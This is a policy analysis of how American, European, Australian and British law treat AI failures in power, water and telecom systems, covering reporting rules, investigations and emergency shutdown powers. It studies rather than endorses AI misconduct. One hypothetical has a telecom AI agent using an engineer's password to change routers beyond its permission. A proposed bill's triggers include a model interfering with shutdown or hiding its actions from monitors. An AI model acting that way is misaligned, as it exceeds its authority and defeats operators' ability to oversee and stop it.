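A long outage in severe weather could easily exceed the first threshold. The hosted model outage still wouldn't count, because a model that is offline isn't doing any of these things. A quiet malfunction wouldn't count either. If a frontier model set the chemical doses for 500 towns and injured hundreds of people by mistake, there would be no criminal intent, and the model would still be under its user's control. The telecom agent is a closer case, but the carrier authorized it to change the routers, so it would be hard to call its mistake a cyber attack.

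These limits have a reasonable defense. A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and the utility can better judge how much to rely on it. Lawmakers were also trying to address dangers that no other regulator covered. But that defense depends on another law dealing with ordinary failures, and in the United States there is often no such law. Both laws also leave out many specialized models. For example, a forecasting model trained only on grid data isn't general-purpose and would be far below California's computing threshold.

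### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

Some American advocates want the president to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include model developers, data centers, makers of AI chips, and the services that deliver models to customers. The group applies four tests that CISA proposed in 2021:

- the sector provides common functions
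- its disruption would be debilitating
- existing arrangements don't manage its risks adequately
- it would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation

Some of the group's arguments apply to accidents as well as attacks. For instance, few AI data centers have backup power for more than a short outage, and one storm could cut power and data lines that share a route.

President Biden's 2024 memorandum did not make space or biotechnology a critical infrastructure sector. Officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not "make sense." Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI is different because space already had regulators and AI faces unusual dangers, such as theft of models and corrupted training data. This answers only part of the objection, because the group's own case is that AI is embedded in almost every sector, which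 is much the same reason officials gave for leaving space out.

Designation would give AI companies a lead agency and a place in national risk planning. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, says the benefits include help during incidents, cybersecurity software and threat intelligence, often for free.

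Designation would compel companies to do very little, because the sector system, as the Congressional Research Service notes, depends largely on their willingness to take part. Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to recognize this, because it separately asks Congress to have CISA develop enforceable security standards. The group also says designation would subject AI companies to federal incident reporting, but that would depend on how CISA finishes its reporting rule.

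A critical infrastructure designation alone wouldn't have prevented the hosted model outage or required the supplier to restore service sooner. At best, a lead agency might have asked the supplier beforehand how many utilities depended on it. An expert quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Congress questions whether AI data centers should be declared critical infrastructure* (2026) thinks designation can help only if it makes responsibility clear and produces a response plan for incidents that have "outgrown a customer support ticket."

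### Who would be in charge?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead because it already manages eight sectors and handles problems that cross between them. But CISA has lost about a third of its staff under President Trump and has scaled back its help for operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). In April, Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee that CISA was "operating at less than half its capacity" and blamed both disputes in Congress and the administration's cuts. In October, CISA began a yearlong review of its services as it tried to rebuild, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

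Other agencies want a role in AI. Hayden predicts a turf war and says that everyone in government would have to agree on the lead agency. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reports that Commerce and Treasury have been more prominent in AI policy under Trump, and that intelligence agencies have competed with Commerce for influence over the testing of AI models. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA has been missing from public discussion of the president's AI task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

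Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk management center, expects the government to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But in CyberScoop's article he warns against just telling a new sector to work like the other 16, because those sectors are "all over the place." CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, also puts less weight on formal roles, saying in March 2026 that relationships should guide which agency leads, according to CyberScoop.

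Andersen has resisted calls to designate AI itself as critical infrastructure. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he sees AI as a capability that depends on critical infrastructure. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he said, giving data centers and communications as examples. CISA is also shifting its focus from broad sectors to the specific systems whose loss would do the most harm.

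Setting priorities makes sense for an agency with fewer staff, and data centers need protection. But a list that included data centers and left out the software they run would miss failures like the hosted model outage, in which the model fails while the data center has power and a working network throughout.

CISA could include the supplier without creating a new sector. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security launched ANCHOR-CI to replace the confidential meetings it had abolished, and according to Hayden, the program lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The supplier could then meet the power, water and telecom operators that use its model and ask which of them could manage without it for two days, though the operators would not have to answer.

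## Must an AI failure be reported and investigated?

An operator usually has to report an AI failure that cuts off power or telephone service to enough people, but the report is about the outage and rarely has to mention AI. The broadest American reporting law, CIRCIA, probably doesn't cover accidental failures, because it applies only to events that happen "without lawful authority." No American agency is permanently responsible for investigating why an AI system in a control room failed.

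### What CIRCIA will require

Under CIRCIA, covered organizations will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Neither deadline applies yet. CISA missed a statutory deadline of October 2025 for its final rule, and then a target of May 2026, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

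The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text of the rules isn't public. The best guide is therefore the proposal from April 2024. Poireault quotes an estimate that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply. They include water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people and telephone companies of any size.

In the proposed rule, CISA (2024) treats a cyber incident as substantial if it leads to any of these effects:

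- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organization's computer systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver services
- unauthorized access that came through a compromised supplier

CISA's examples of the second effect include an incident that noticeably raises the chance of releasing a hazardous chemical used in water purification, and one that stops a carrier from delivering 911 calls. The water dosing and telecom agent cases would both qualify if judged only by their effects.

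### Can a malfunction lack "lawful authority"?

An event has to be a cyber incident before its effects can make it reportable. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it. CIRCIA uses this definition but leaves out dangers that are only imminent, so operators don't have to report near misses.

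CISA's proposed rule covers substantial cyber incidents "regardless of cause." CISA uses the phrase to mean any method of attack, not all hazards, and the causes it lists are things like ransomware and compromised suppliers. When a company knows the cause for certain, it has to report the incident only if it was "perpetrated without lawful authority."

CISA also gives an example close to an AI failure, in which a contractor working within its contract accidentally misconfigures a device and causes an outage. Nobody has to report the outage, because Congress excluded incidents caused in good faith at the request of the system's owner. It would be odd to excuse the contractor's mistake but require a report when the company's own software misconfigures the device.

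The argument for reporting is stronger when an AI agent exceeds its permissions. Suppose a carrier allowed its agent to change ten routers, and the agent found an engineer's password and used it to change the carrier's other routers. Nobody with authority approved those changes. The definition of an incident doesn't require a human intruder, so the carrier could reasonably conclude that the agent had acted without lawful authority. This argument wouldn't apply to a forecasting model or dosing controller that did its assigned job badly.

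While the cause is still unknown, however, a company must report if it reasonably believes that the incident may have been unauthorized. In the telecom agent case, locked-out engineers might well suspect an attack for the first several hours. If they find within the 72 hours that their own agent caused the incident, the carrier apparently no longer has to report. CISA would therefore tend to hear about accidents only when companies mistake them for attacks.

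CISA has a reasonable defense. Congress passed CIRCIA largely in response to attacks such as the SolarWinds compromise, in which hackers tampered with software updates, and it wanted CISA to study attackers' methods and warn other potential victims. If every software bug had to be reported, the reports about hackers could be harder to find. CISA also can't remove the words "without lawful authority," because they are in the statute. The final rule is therefore unlikely to require reports of ordinary malfunctions.

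Operators can still report voluntarily, but the new online form CISA announced on November 9 is not designed for accidents. It asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat, according to Mascellino.

Australia's infrastructure law has a similar limit. Operators must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours, but the definition covers only *unauthorised* access, modification or impairment.

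### American duties that depend on the outage

Other American reporting duties depend on how much service the public has lost. The Department of Energy's *Electric Disturbance Events (DOE-417)* describes a form that utilities must file after a large enough disturbance. The form has 26 criteria, according to *Feedback on the Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report, OE-417*. If at least 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or more, the utility must report it within six hours and file a final report within 72 hours. The deadline is one hour for the most urgent events, which include deliberately disconnecting 100 megawatts or more of demand to protect the grid.

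All three operators in the shared grid forecast case would probably have to file a report within an hour of starting their rotating blackouts, but they wouldn't have to name the company that supplied the forecast. Under an earlier version of the Department of Energy's instructions, utilities filled in the line on "cyber attributes" only for certain cyber incidents and attempted compromises. An official who read all three reports could easily conclude that the cold caused the shortages.

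The FCC's long-standing outage rules work much the same way for telephone service. A carrier must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes, the equivalent of 30,000 people losing service for half an hour. It must also report some failures that affect 911 centers. Most carriers must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering the outage, file an initial report within three days and send a final report, with the root cause, within 30 days. The FCC keeps these reports confidential, so another carrier that uses the same AI agent can't learn from them unless the FCC publishes its findings.

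Federal drinking water rules require a utility to warn its customers within 24 hours of learning about an emergency, such as the failure of a key treatment process, that could seriously harm their health in the short term. The utility must also consult its state regulator within the same period. The rules apply to very small utilities too.

### Three European duties

NIS2 requires companies to report significant incidents to their national cybersecurity response team or regulator. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to other people. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours, an initial assessment within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. Accidents must be reported as well as attacks, and the early warning must state whether the company suspects a malicious act. The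 final report must give the likely root cause or type of threat.

Cloud providers have more precise thresholds. An incident is significant if it makes a service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The supplier in the hosted model outage would therefore have to report if it counts as a cloud provider. CIRCIA would be much less useful there, because the proposed rule doesn't require a supplier to report just because its failure harmed its customers. CISA would require a report only if the supplier is itself a covered organization and suffers a substantial cyber incident of its own.

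Under the CER Directive, a critical entity must notify its regulator of an actual or potential significant disruption within 24 hours, unless it is operationally unable to. The notification must include any available information needed to understand the cause. Where relevant, the entity must follow up with a detailed report within a month. Like CER's other duties, these begin only in mid-2027 for many operators and don't apply to telecom or cloud companies.

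The AI Act is the only one of the three that requires a report about the AI system itself. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk infrastructure system must report serious incidents to the authority that supervises AI products. The provider generally has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but 10 if the system may have caused a death and two for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authority.

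The word "irreversible" could make the two-day deadline almost useless. Power and telephone service nearly always come back, so under a strict reading the deadline would apply to little beyond destroyed equipment. A regulator could argue that a long blackout does irreversible damage even if power eventually returns, but that stretches the text. The Act also excuses some providers from most of this reporting if other EU laws already impose equivalent duties on them. It is debatable whether a NIS2 report that doesn't mention AI is equivalent.

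Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties. In the EU, they must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and the voluntary code that helps them comply uses the same two-day deadline and the word "irreversible." California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, but not an ordinary outage.

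### The rules applied to two test cases

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Unauthorized act needed? | Must the report mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed) | Substantial cyber incident | Covered organizations | 72 hours | Yes | No |
| US electricity form | Disturbance above a set size | Utilities and grid operators | 1 or 6 hours for large outages | No | No |
| FCC outage rules | Large loss of telephone service | Carriers | 2 hours, 3 days and 30 days for most | No | No, but must give root cause |
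| US drinking water rules | Serious short-term danger to health | Water utilities | 24 hours | No | No |
| NIS2 | Significant incident in computer systems | Covered companies | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | No | No, but must give likely cause |
| CER | Significant disruption of a service | Critical entities outside finance and digital infrastructure | 24 hours, then a month | No | No, but must give available information on cause |
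| AI Act (from December 2027) | Serious incident linked to high-risk AI | Provider, with notice from the operator | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | Yes |

In the water dosing case, the American utility would have to warn its customers and consult the state within a day. It serves about 4,000 people, so the proposed CIRCIA rule would cover it. After the attacks of July 2026, its staff might at first suspect a hacker, but once they traced the overdose to a dirty sensor and the controller's response, they would have nothing to report to CISA. The state would learn that the water was caustic, but these rules wouldn't require anyone to tell it which controller set the dose or require the vendor to warn other towns.

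At a European utility of that size, probably none of the three EU duties would apply. At a large plant with critical-entity status, the operator would have 24 hours to notify its regulator under CER. The controller's provider would have 15 days to report under the AI Act if the burns were serious. A European authority could then ask who else had bought the controller.

In the telecom agent case, an American carrier would have to notify the FCC within two hours, well before its engineers reached the routers. A month later it would have to report the root cause. It could truthfully call the cause a configuration error and not mention the agent, although FCC staff could ask what had made the change. In Europe, NIS2 would require all three stages of reporting. The AI Act would apply only if the agent were high-risk, which is doubtful. If it were, a death caused by a failed emergency call could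 trigger the 10-day deadline, since the Act covers harm that a system causes indirectly.

### Who finds the cause?

A company's own engineers usually investigate first, and for most failures nobody else does. After a major American blackout, FERC and NERC often run a joint inquiry. After the 2003 blackout, the American and Canadian governments appointed a special task force instead. FCC staff investigate some large telephone outages.

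There may be no agency with both the authority and the expertise to investigate the water dosing case. The US Chemical Safety Board would be a natural choice because it investigates serious chemical accidents and has no power to punish anyone, but its mandate covers releases into the outside air. The sodium hydroxide in this case went into the pipes. The state water regulator would probably investigate, but it may not employ anyone who can examine an AI controller.

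In Europe, grid operators and regulators form an expert panel after the most severe grid failures, as they did after the 2025 failure in Spain and Portugal. That panel relied partly on power companies to cooperate and had trouble getting complete data from some of them. An AI supplier could be even less willing to help, since its records might reveal how its product works.

### Getting the model's records

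FERC and the FCC can subpoena documents in an investigation, including from companies they don't regulate. In the shared grid forecast case, FERC could therefore demand the forecasting model's logs directly from the supplier. The supplier might go to court over trade secrets, but a judge can protect those and still order the supplier to hand over the logs.

The greater difficulty is that the logs may not exist. No general rule in American law requires infrastructure AI suppliers to keep records of their models' inputs and outputs. Poireault reports that the proposed CIRCIA rule would require covered organizations to keep logs and other evidence for two years, but only for incidents they must report. A supplier that updates a hosted model every few weeks might no longer have the version that failed.

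The old version of the model matters because logs record what it did but often not why. If investigators have that version and the same inputs, they can run the model again, change one input at a time and see when the error disappears. They can't do this with a human operator, so in this respect an AI failure could be easier to investigate than a human mistake.

The EU AI Act has better rules for preserving and obtaining evidence. Providers and operators of high-risk systems must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can demand technical documentation and training data, and source code in more limited circumstances. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. These rules will not cover any forecasting system or agent that isn't high-risk.

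### Should there be a no-fault investigator?

Aviation has a well-tested alternative. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to prevent further ones but can't fine anyone, and a separate agency regulates airlines. The board lets manufacturers contribute technical experts but keeps their lawyers out of the investigation, and parties in a lawsuit for damages can't use its conclusions as evidence. It also investigates pipeline accidents, so it already covers some critical infrastructure.

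The National Transportation Safety Board has shown that it can investigate AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found from the car's recorded data that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The board also criticized the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. Because it looked beyond the software and the driver, it found fault with Uber's safety practices and Arizona's oversight as well.

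A company has less reason to be frank when the investigator can also punish it. FCC staff who studied AT&T's 2024 outage referred the company to the commission's enforcement bureau. Enforcement is sometimes necessary, but if a carrier expects it, the carrier will probably have its lawyers write the account of what its AI agent did.

The closest American equivalent in computing was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022. It had no power to subpoena documents, and some of its members worked for technology companies that might have had an interest in the findings. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members in January 2025. A new investigator would need a firmer legal basis and the power to demand records.

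Operators could fairly object that they already report too much. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by Patrick Miller, notes that a utility may have to report one cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A 2023 Homeland Security report counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements already in effect. Under CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a substantially similar report to another agency would suffice only if CISA and that agency have an agreement. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But an investigator wouldn't need another reporting system. It could receive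 copies of the electricity, telephone and water reports and choose a few cases to investigate.

Reporting a problem can bring legal trouble, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and this is harder to deal with. CIRCIA will protect reports from public records requests and from use in enforcement, but Poireault quotes an expert who warns that this protection doesn't cover the underlying incident. That limit seems right. Residents burned by caustic water should be able to use the controller's logs in court, even if they can't use an investigator's opinion about those logs.

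There may also be too few serious AI failures to keep a new agency busy, at least at first. Congress could instead extend the transportation board's mandate and fund a small team of AI specialists there. An even cheaper first step would be to add a question to the existing outage forms asking whether an automated system made or recommended the decision that led to the outage, and who supplied that system. If three reports from one cold night named the same supplier, officials would know to look at that supplier's system first.

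## What may a government do while a failure is under way?

Most American emergency powers depend on the harm, whatever caused it, so officials could order extra electricity or bottled water after an AI failure much as they would after a storm. But few of these powers let officials order an operator to switch off an AI system or a supplier to restore a failed model. Australia and Britain have broader emergency laws, but ministers there can use them only when ordinary powers are not enough.

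| Power | Who uses it | How long it lasts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Power Act, section 215A | Energy Secretary, after a written directive from the President | 15 days, renewable | Usually electricity customers |
| US Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy Secretary | As long as the order states, but 90 days, renewable, if it conflicts with environmental law | The companies agree on a price or FERC sets one; customers usually bear it |
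| US Communications Act, section 706 | President | Radio: no fixed limit. Wire: at most six months after a war or threat of war ends | Federal government, for facilities it takes over |
| US Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1431 | EPA | No fixed limit | Whoever the EPA orders to act |
| Australia's 2018 infrastructure act | Responsible minister, through the head of the department | 20 days, renewable | Mostly the operator |
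| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if there is no time | 30 days, but about a week unless Parliament approves | Depends on the regulations, which can take property without compensation |

### Two powers over the American grid

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in December 2015, gives the Energy Secretary emergency powers once the President identifies a "grid security emergency." The Secretary can then issue any orders he or she considers necessary to protect or restore the reliability of the high-voltage grid. These orders can bind NERC and any owner, user or operator of critical grid equipment. The Secretary could probably order a grid operator to disconnect a forecasting model or lock an AI agent out of its control room.

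An accidental AI malfunction doesn't meet the trigger for emergency orders, however much damage it does, because the U.S. Code requires a solar storm, a direct physical attack, or a "malicious act" using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse. A president who mistook the malfunction for an attack might still declare an emergency, but the orders would lose their legal basis once engineers found the real cause.

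Section 202(c), which dates from 1935, has a much wider trigger. It applies in wartime and whenever a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes" create an emergency. The Energy Department's rules, eCFR's *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities*, define an emergency as an unexpected inadequate supply of electricity. Their examples include equipment breakdowns and unforeseen events that the company could not reasonably have prevented. The rules also accept that inadequate planning can lead to an emergency. An AI failure that leaves a region short of power should therefore qualify, even if it was a bad forecast that the grid operator could have prevented by buying a second one.

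There is a partial precedent for using section 202(c) after a software failure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), the department used it in Connecticut and New York after the blackout of August 2003, which began when an alarm system failed and nobody noticed. The department did not have to show that the software error was malicious.

Section 202(c) is weak in what it lets the Secretary order. It covers temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, but doesn't mention software. If an AI system made thousands of batteries charge and discharge erratically, the best order would be to stop using them. The Congressional Research Service found no order on the department's website that told a generator to reduce its output or shut down, so that use of the section is untested. The power that could reach the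 software is reserved mainly for attacks, so an accidental AI failure falls under section 202(c), with its narrower remedies.

Regional reliability coordinators and grid operators can respond faster than the government can by using either power. Under NERC's standards, a coordinator can give grid companies binding instructions in real time, and grid operators can cut off customers to protect the system without asking the federal government.

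### The Campbell coal plant

From 2000 to October 1, 2026, the Energy Department used section 202(c) in response to 39 events, 23 of them weather-related. Some orders were very short. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, the department let 17 generating units exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

In 2025 the Trump administration began using the same power to stop old power plants from closing. The first order covered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and came in May, shortly before the plant was due to shut. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure, and the grid operator doesn't appear to have asked for the order. The department then renewed the order several times. Canary Media reports that a lawyer for the plant's owner put the net cost at $43 million, while opponents' estimates were much higher. The owner wants to recover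 its costs from customers in the Midwest.

Michigan and others sued, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, struck down the order. The court held in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department "in particular, as opposed to by the states." States ordinarily decide when a power plant should retire.

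The case illustrates the main objection to broad emergency powers, that officials can use them to get around ordinary decisions they dislike. President Trump had declared an energy emergency on the first day of his term. In *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*, Kranz (2026) notes that commentators across the political spectrum have questioned whether the administration's wider use of emergency powers is legitimate.

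The court's limits should do little harm in a real AI failure. A sudden shortage across three grids in freezing weather is urgent, and one state can't order a power plant in another to run. The ruling would matter more if the department wanted to keep a spare power plant open for years in case a forecasting model failed. A bill in Congress, the Energy Bills Relief Act, would go further by limiting section 202(c) to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months. The department could still respond to a sudden software failure under the bill.

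### Closing a radio mast

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president power over communications. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes this as a power to control wire and radio facilities during wartime or a national emergency, but the text of the section distinguishes more sharply between those two situations.

The President can suspend federal radio rules, close radio stations or put them under government control after proclaiming a "public peril or disaster or other national emergency". The President must consider this necessary for national security or defense. Similar powers over wire communications are available only when there is a war or a threat of war.

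In the telecom agent case, the bad configuration is in the core routers, which are mostly linked by cable. Those links fall under the wire power, which the President couldn't use here, and taking over the network would not repair the routers. The President could in theory use the radio power to order a failed carrier to turn off its masts, so that phones would look for another network. In the Rogers outage, many phones stayed connected to the failed one. A sensible carrier would turn off its masts without an order, if its engineers could still reach the controls.

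A power to close radio stations is also dangerous because a president could use it to silence broadcasters. JURIST objects that the President can act without Congress. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls the powers "nebulous." Congress could reduce the danger by replacing section 706 with a power limited to restoring service and emergency calls, at least for ordinary outages.

### Unsafe drinking water

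The EPA has a power that fits the water dosing case much better. *Emergency powers*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the agency act when a contaminant in a public water system may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, and state and local authorities have not acted to protect people. Congress added deliberate attacks to this section in 2002, but the part about contaminants applies whatever the cause.

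*Updated Guidance on Emergency Authority under Section 1431* (Kelley and Leff, 2018) interprets the section broadly. A contaminant can be any substance in the water, so sodium hydroxide counts. The EPA doesn't have to show that anyone has broken a rule or fallen ill, and the danger can come from bathing as well as drinking. The guidance's examples include a loss of water pressure caused by a power cut, so the EPA could also use this authority after a blackout.

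The EPA can order whatever is reasonably necessary to protect health. It could probably make the utility turn off the AI controller and dose by hand, and require anyone who contributed to the danger, which might include the vendor, to provide bottled water. The guidance also mentions orders for information about impending emergencies, so the EPA could try to make the vendor name other towns with the same controller. The vendor would probably argue that the danger elsewhere was speculative, which is a reason not to act under the guidance.

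State officials would probably act first, once residents reported burns. The EPA could still step in if the state's response was inadequate or the state asked for help. EPA headquarters typically gives regional staff feedback on a proposed order within 24 to 48 hours, sometimes sooner when the danger is acute. An order on that schedule would come too late to prevent the first injuries but could protect other towns.

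### Emergency or major disaster?

Federal relief after a disaster comes mainly through the Stafford Act, which provides for emergencies and major disasters. An emergency is any occasion when the President decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. The major disaster category covers natural catastrophes and, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion."

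A blackout caused only by an AI malfunction would therefore be an emergency but not a major disaster. President Bush declared an emergency in New York after the 2003 blackout. President Obama declared one in 2016 over lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan, but his administration refused the state's request for a major disaster declaration because the contamination was man-made. If an AI malfunction set off a large fire, the fire could qualify as a major disaster even though the malfunction would not.

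According to FEMA's *Stafford Act*, the President can declare a major disaster only if a governor or tribal leader asks for one, but can sometimes declare an emergency without a request.

The category also affects how much federal aid is available and what it can be used for. Aid for a single emergency is capped at $5 million unless the President finds an immediate need for more and reports to Congress. Aid under a major disaster declaration has no such cap, and it can also pay to rebuild public facilities, support people who have lost work and fund projects that reduce future damage. An AI failure may leave little to rebuild, so the rebuilding money would often matter less than it does after a hurricane. Money for preventing a repeat could matter a good deal, and an emergency declaration doesn't provide it.

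Whether a failure is declared an emergency or a major disaster may depend on the weather. In February 2021, President Biden declared an emergency in Texas because of the winter storm, and five days later he declared a major disaster. In the shared grid forecast case, a governor could describe the record cold as a natural catastrophe, even though the AI model's error caused much of the shortage.

### Australia's directions and Britain's regulations

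The Australian government can order an individual operator to hand over information or take a particular action, such as disconnecting an AI controller, if the minister authorizes the order. Refusing to take the action can be a crime. When the power began in 2021, it covered only serious cyber incidents. Amendments in 2024 extended it to other incidents that affect critical infrastructure, including accidents.

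The incident must seriously threaten the country's social or economic stability, its defense or its national security. There must also be no other regulatory system that could provide a practical and effective response, and the minister can only authorize an order to act if the operator is unwilling or unable to resolve the problem. These conditions sensibly guard against ministerial overreach, but checking them takes time.

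The 2024 extension did not include the strongest power, which lets the government's cyber specialists work on an operator's systems themselves. That power still requires a cyber incident, which Australian law limits to unauthorized acts. In an accidental AI failure, the government can therefore tell an operator what to do but can't send in its specialists without the operator's consent. An operator that has cut its technical staff might need the specialists' help more than it needs instructions.

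Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, by contrast, an emergency includes any event, whatever its cause, that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting water or energy supplies or a communication system. All four test cases could therefore qualify if they were serious enough.

Ministers can then make temporary regulations with much the same force as an act of Parliament. They could use these to requisition equipment or order operators to disconnect a model. The regulations must be proportionate and can't ban strikes or introduce conscription. Ministers can use them only if existing law might be too slow or ineffective. They did not use this power even during the Covid pandemic, when they relied on other legislation. In a blackout they would probably turn first to the Electricity Act 1989, which lets them direct power companies in order to reduce the effects of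 a civil emergency.

### Who can order a model switched off?

An operator can normally stop using its own AI system, and in most failures that is the quickest solution. A government order matters when the operator refuses, or when so many operators use the same model that it makes more sense to address the order to the supplier.

The EU's AI Act lets national authorities investigate an AI system that endangers health or safety and order its supplier or operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. They can allow up to 15 working days, so the process suits a control system that keeps making mistakes better than a blackout that needs an immediate response.

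The United States has no general equivalent for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one on July 23, 2026. Their bill came days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with over $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from that system. These companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down completely. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps, acting through CISA and consulting the Commerce Secretary and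 the Director of National Intelligence.

The qualifying incidents include:

- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment of the system's abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, including disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure

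The bill's trigger doesn't require an attacker, which is unusual among American proposals. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking the department would not suspend the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, whereas section 215A requires the President to renew the basis for an order every 15 days. Adding a similar limit would be an easy way to improve the bill.

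PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 9917 (119th)*, lists the bill as referred to the House Homeland Security Committee, with no further activity. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The danger of switching off too fast

A shutdown order could cause the kind of failure it is meant to stop. If dozens of utilities depend on one model, an order to turn it off would cut them all off from it at the same time, as a hosted model outage would.

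Stopping a very large model at several data centers also carries a physical risk, because it could raise grid voltage when the grid might already be in trouble. The effect could be a smaller version of what happened in 2024, when data centers in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing power and voltage rose.

How quickly an AI system can safely be shut off depends on what it does. A utility should immediately stop an AI controller that is adding too much sodium hydroxide, because slightly acidic water for a few hours is much less dangerous than caustic water. If the system balances a power grid, it would usually be better to hand control to staff or conventional software before shutting it off. An order could also stop a model from sending commands but let it keep giving advice, or move operators to a backup in groups.

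The bill partly accounts for this. When CISA writes its rules on shutdown capability, it would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as gentler steps such as slowing a model down or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But the section on emergency orders requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident, and doesn't expressly require officials to weigh the harm a shutdown might do. The company would have to notify operators and users as soon as practicable, which could be after the model had stopped. Congress could require advance notice to power, water and telecom operators unless the delay would be more dangerous.

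### The powers applied to two test cases

Section 202(c) would clearly apply in the shared grid forecast case, while section 215A would not help. The Energy Secretary could let power plants exceed pollution limits or order temporary connections to a grid with power to spare. In 2026 the department also began authorizing grid operators to call on their customers' backup generators, though it is unclear how much the generators have run.

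These orders would help more on the second night than the first, because large plants start slowly. The three operators wouldn't need an order to stop using the forecast, because they would know by evening that it was wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't apply in any case, because a specialized forecasting model would cost far less than $100 million to develop.

Australia's national energy market operator can already direct power plants to run, so the minister might be unable to show that no other system offered an effective response. In Britain, the blackouts could count as an emergency, but the government's existing powers over electricity would probably be enough to deal with them.

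The hosted model outage is harder to address because the operators want the model back, and none of the American powers described here clearly lets an official order the supplier to restore it. Section 202(c) could help with any electricity shortage, and a 2025 order that required Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around power lines suggests the department might try to order repairs as well. But the utilities are already trying to make repairs, and an order would not give them more staff. The storm could support a major disaster declaration if a governor asked for one, and federal money could then help pay for outside crews and generators.

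The shutdown bill would add little, because the model is already off. The bill's milder measures include returning to an earlier version, which is what the operators need. But an offline model isn't behaving in an unintended way in the ordinary sense, so the Secretary might have no qualifying incident to base an order on.

An Australian minister might be able to order the supplier to return to the previous version if Australian law covered the supplier, for instance as an important data processor. British emergency regulations could require the supplier to restore service to power and water companies before its other customers. Either government would have trouble enforcing its order if the supplier's staff and data centers were all abroad. An order would also achieve little if the supplier's engineers were already working as fast as they could.

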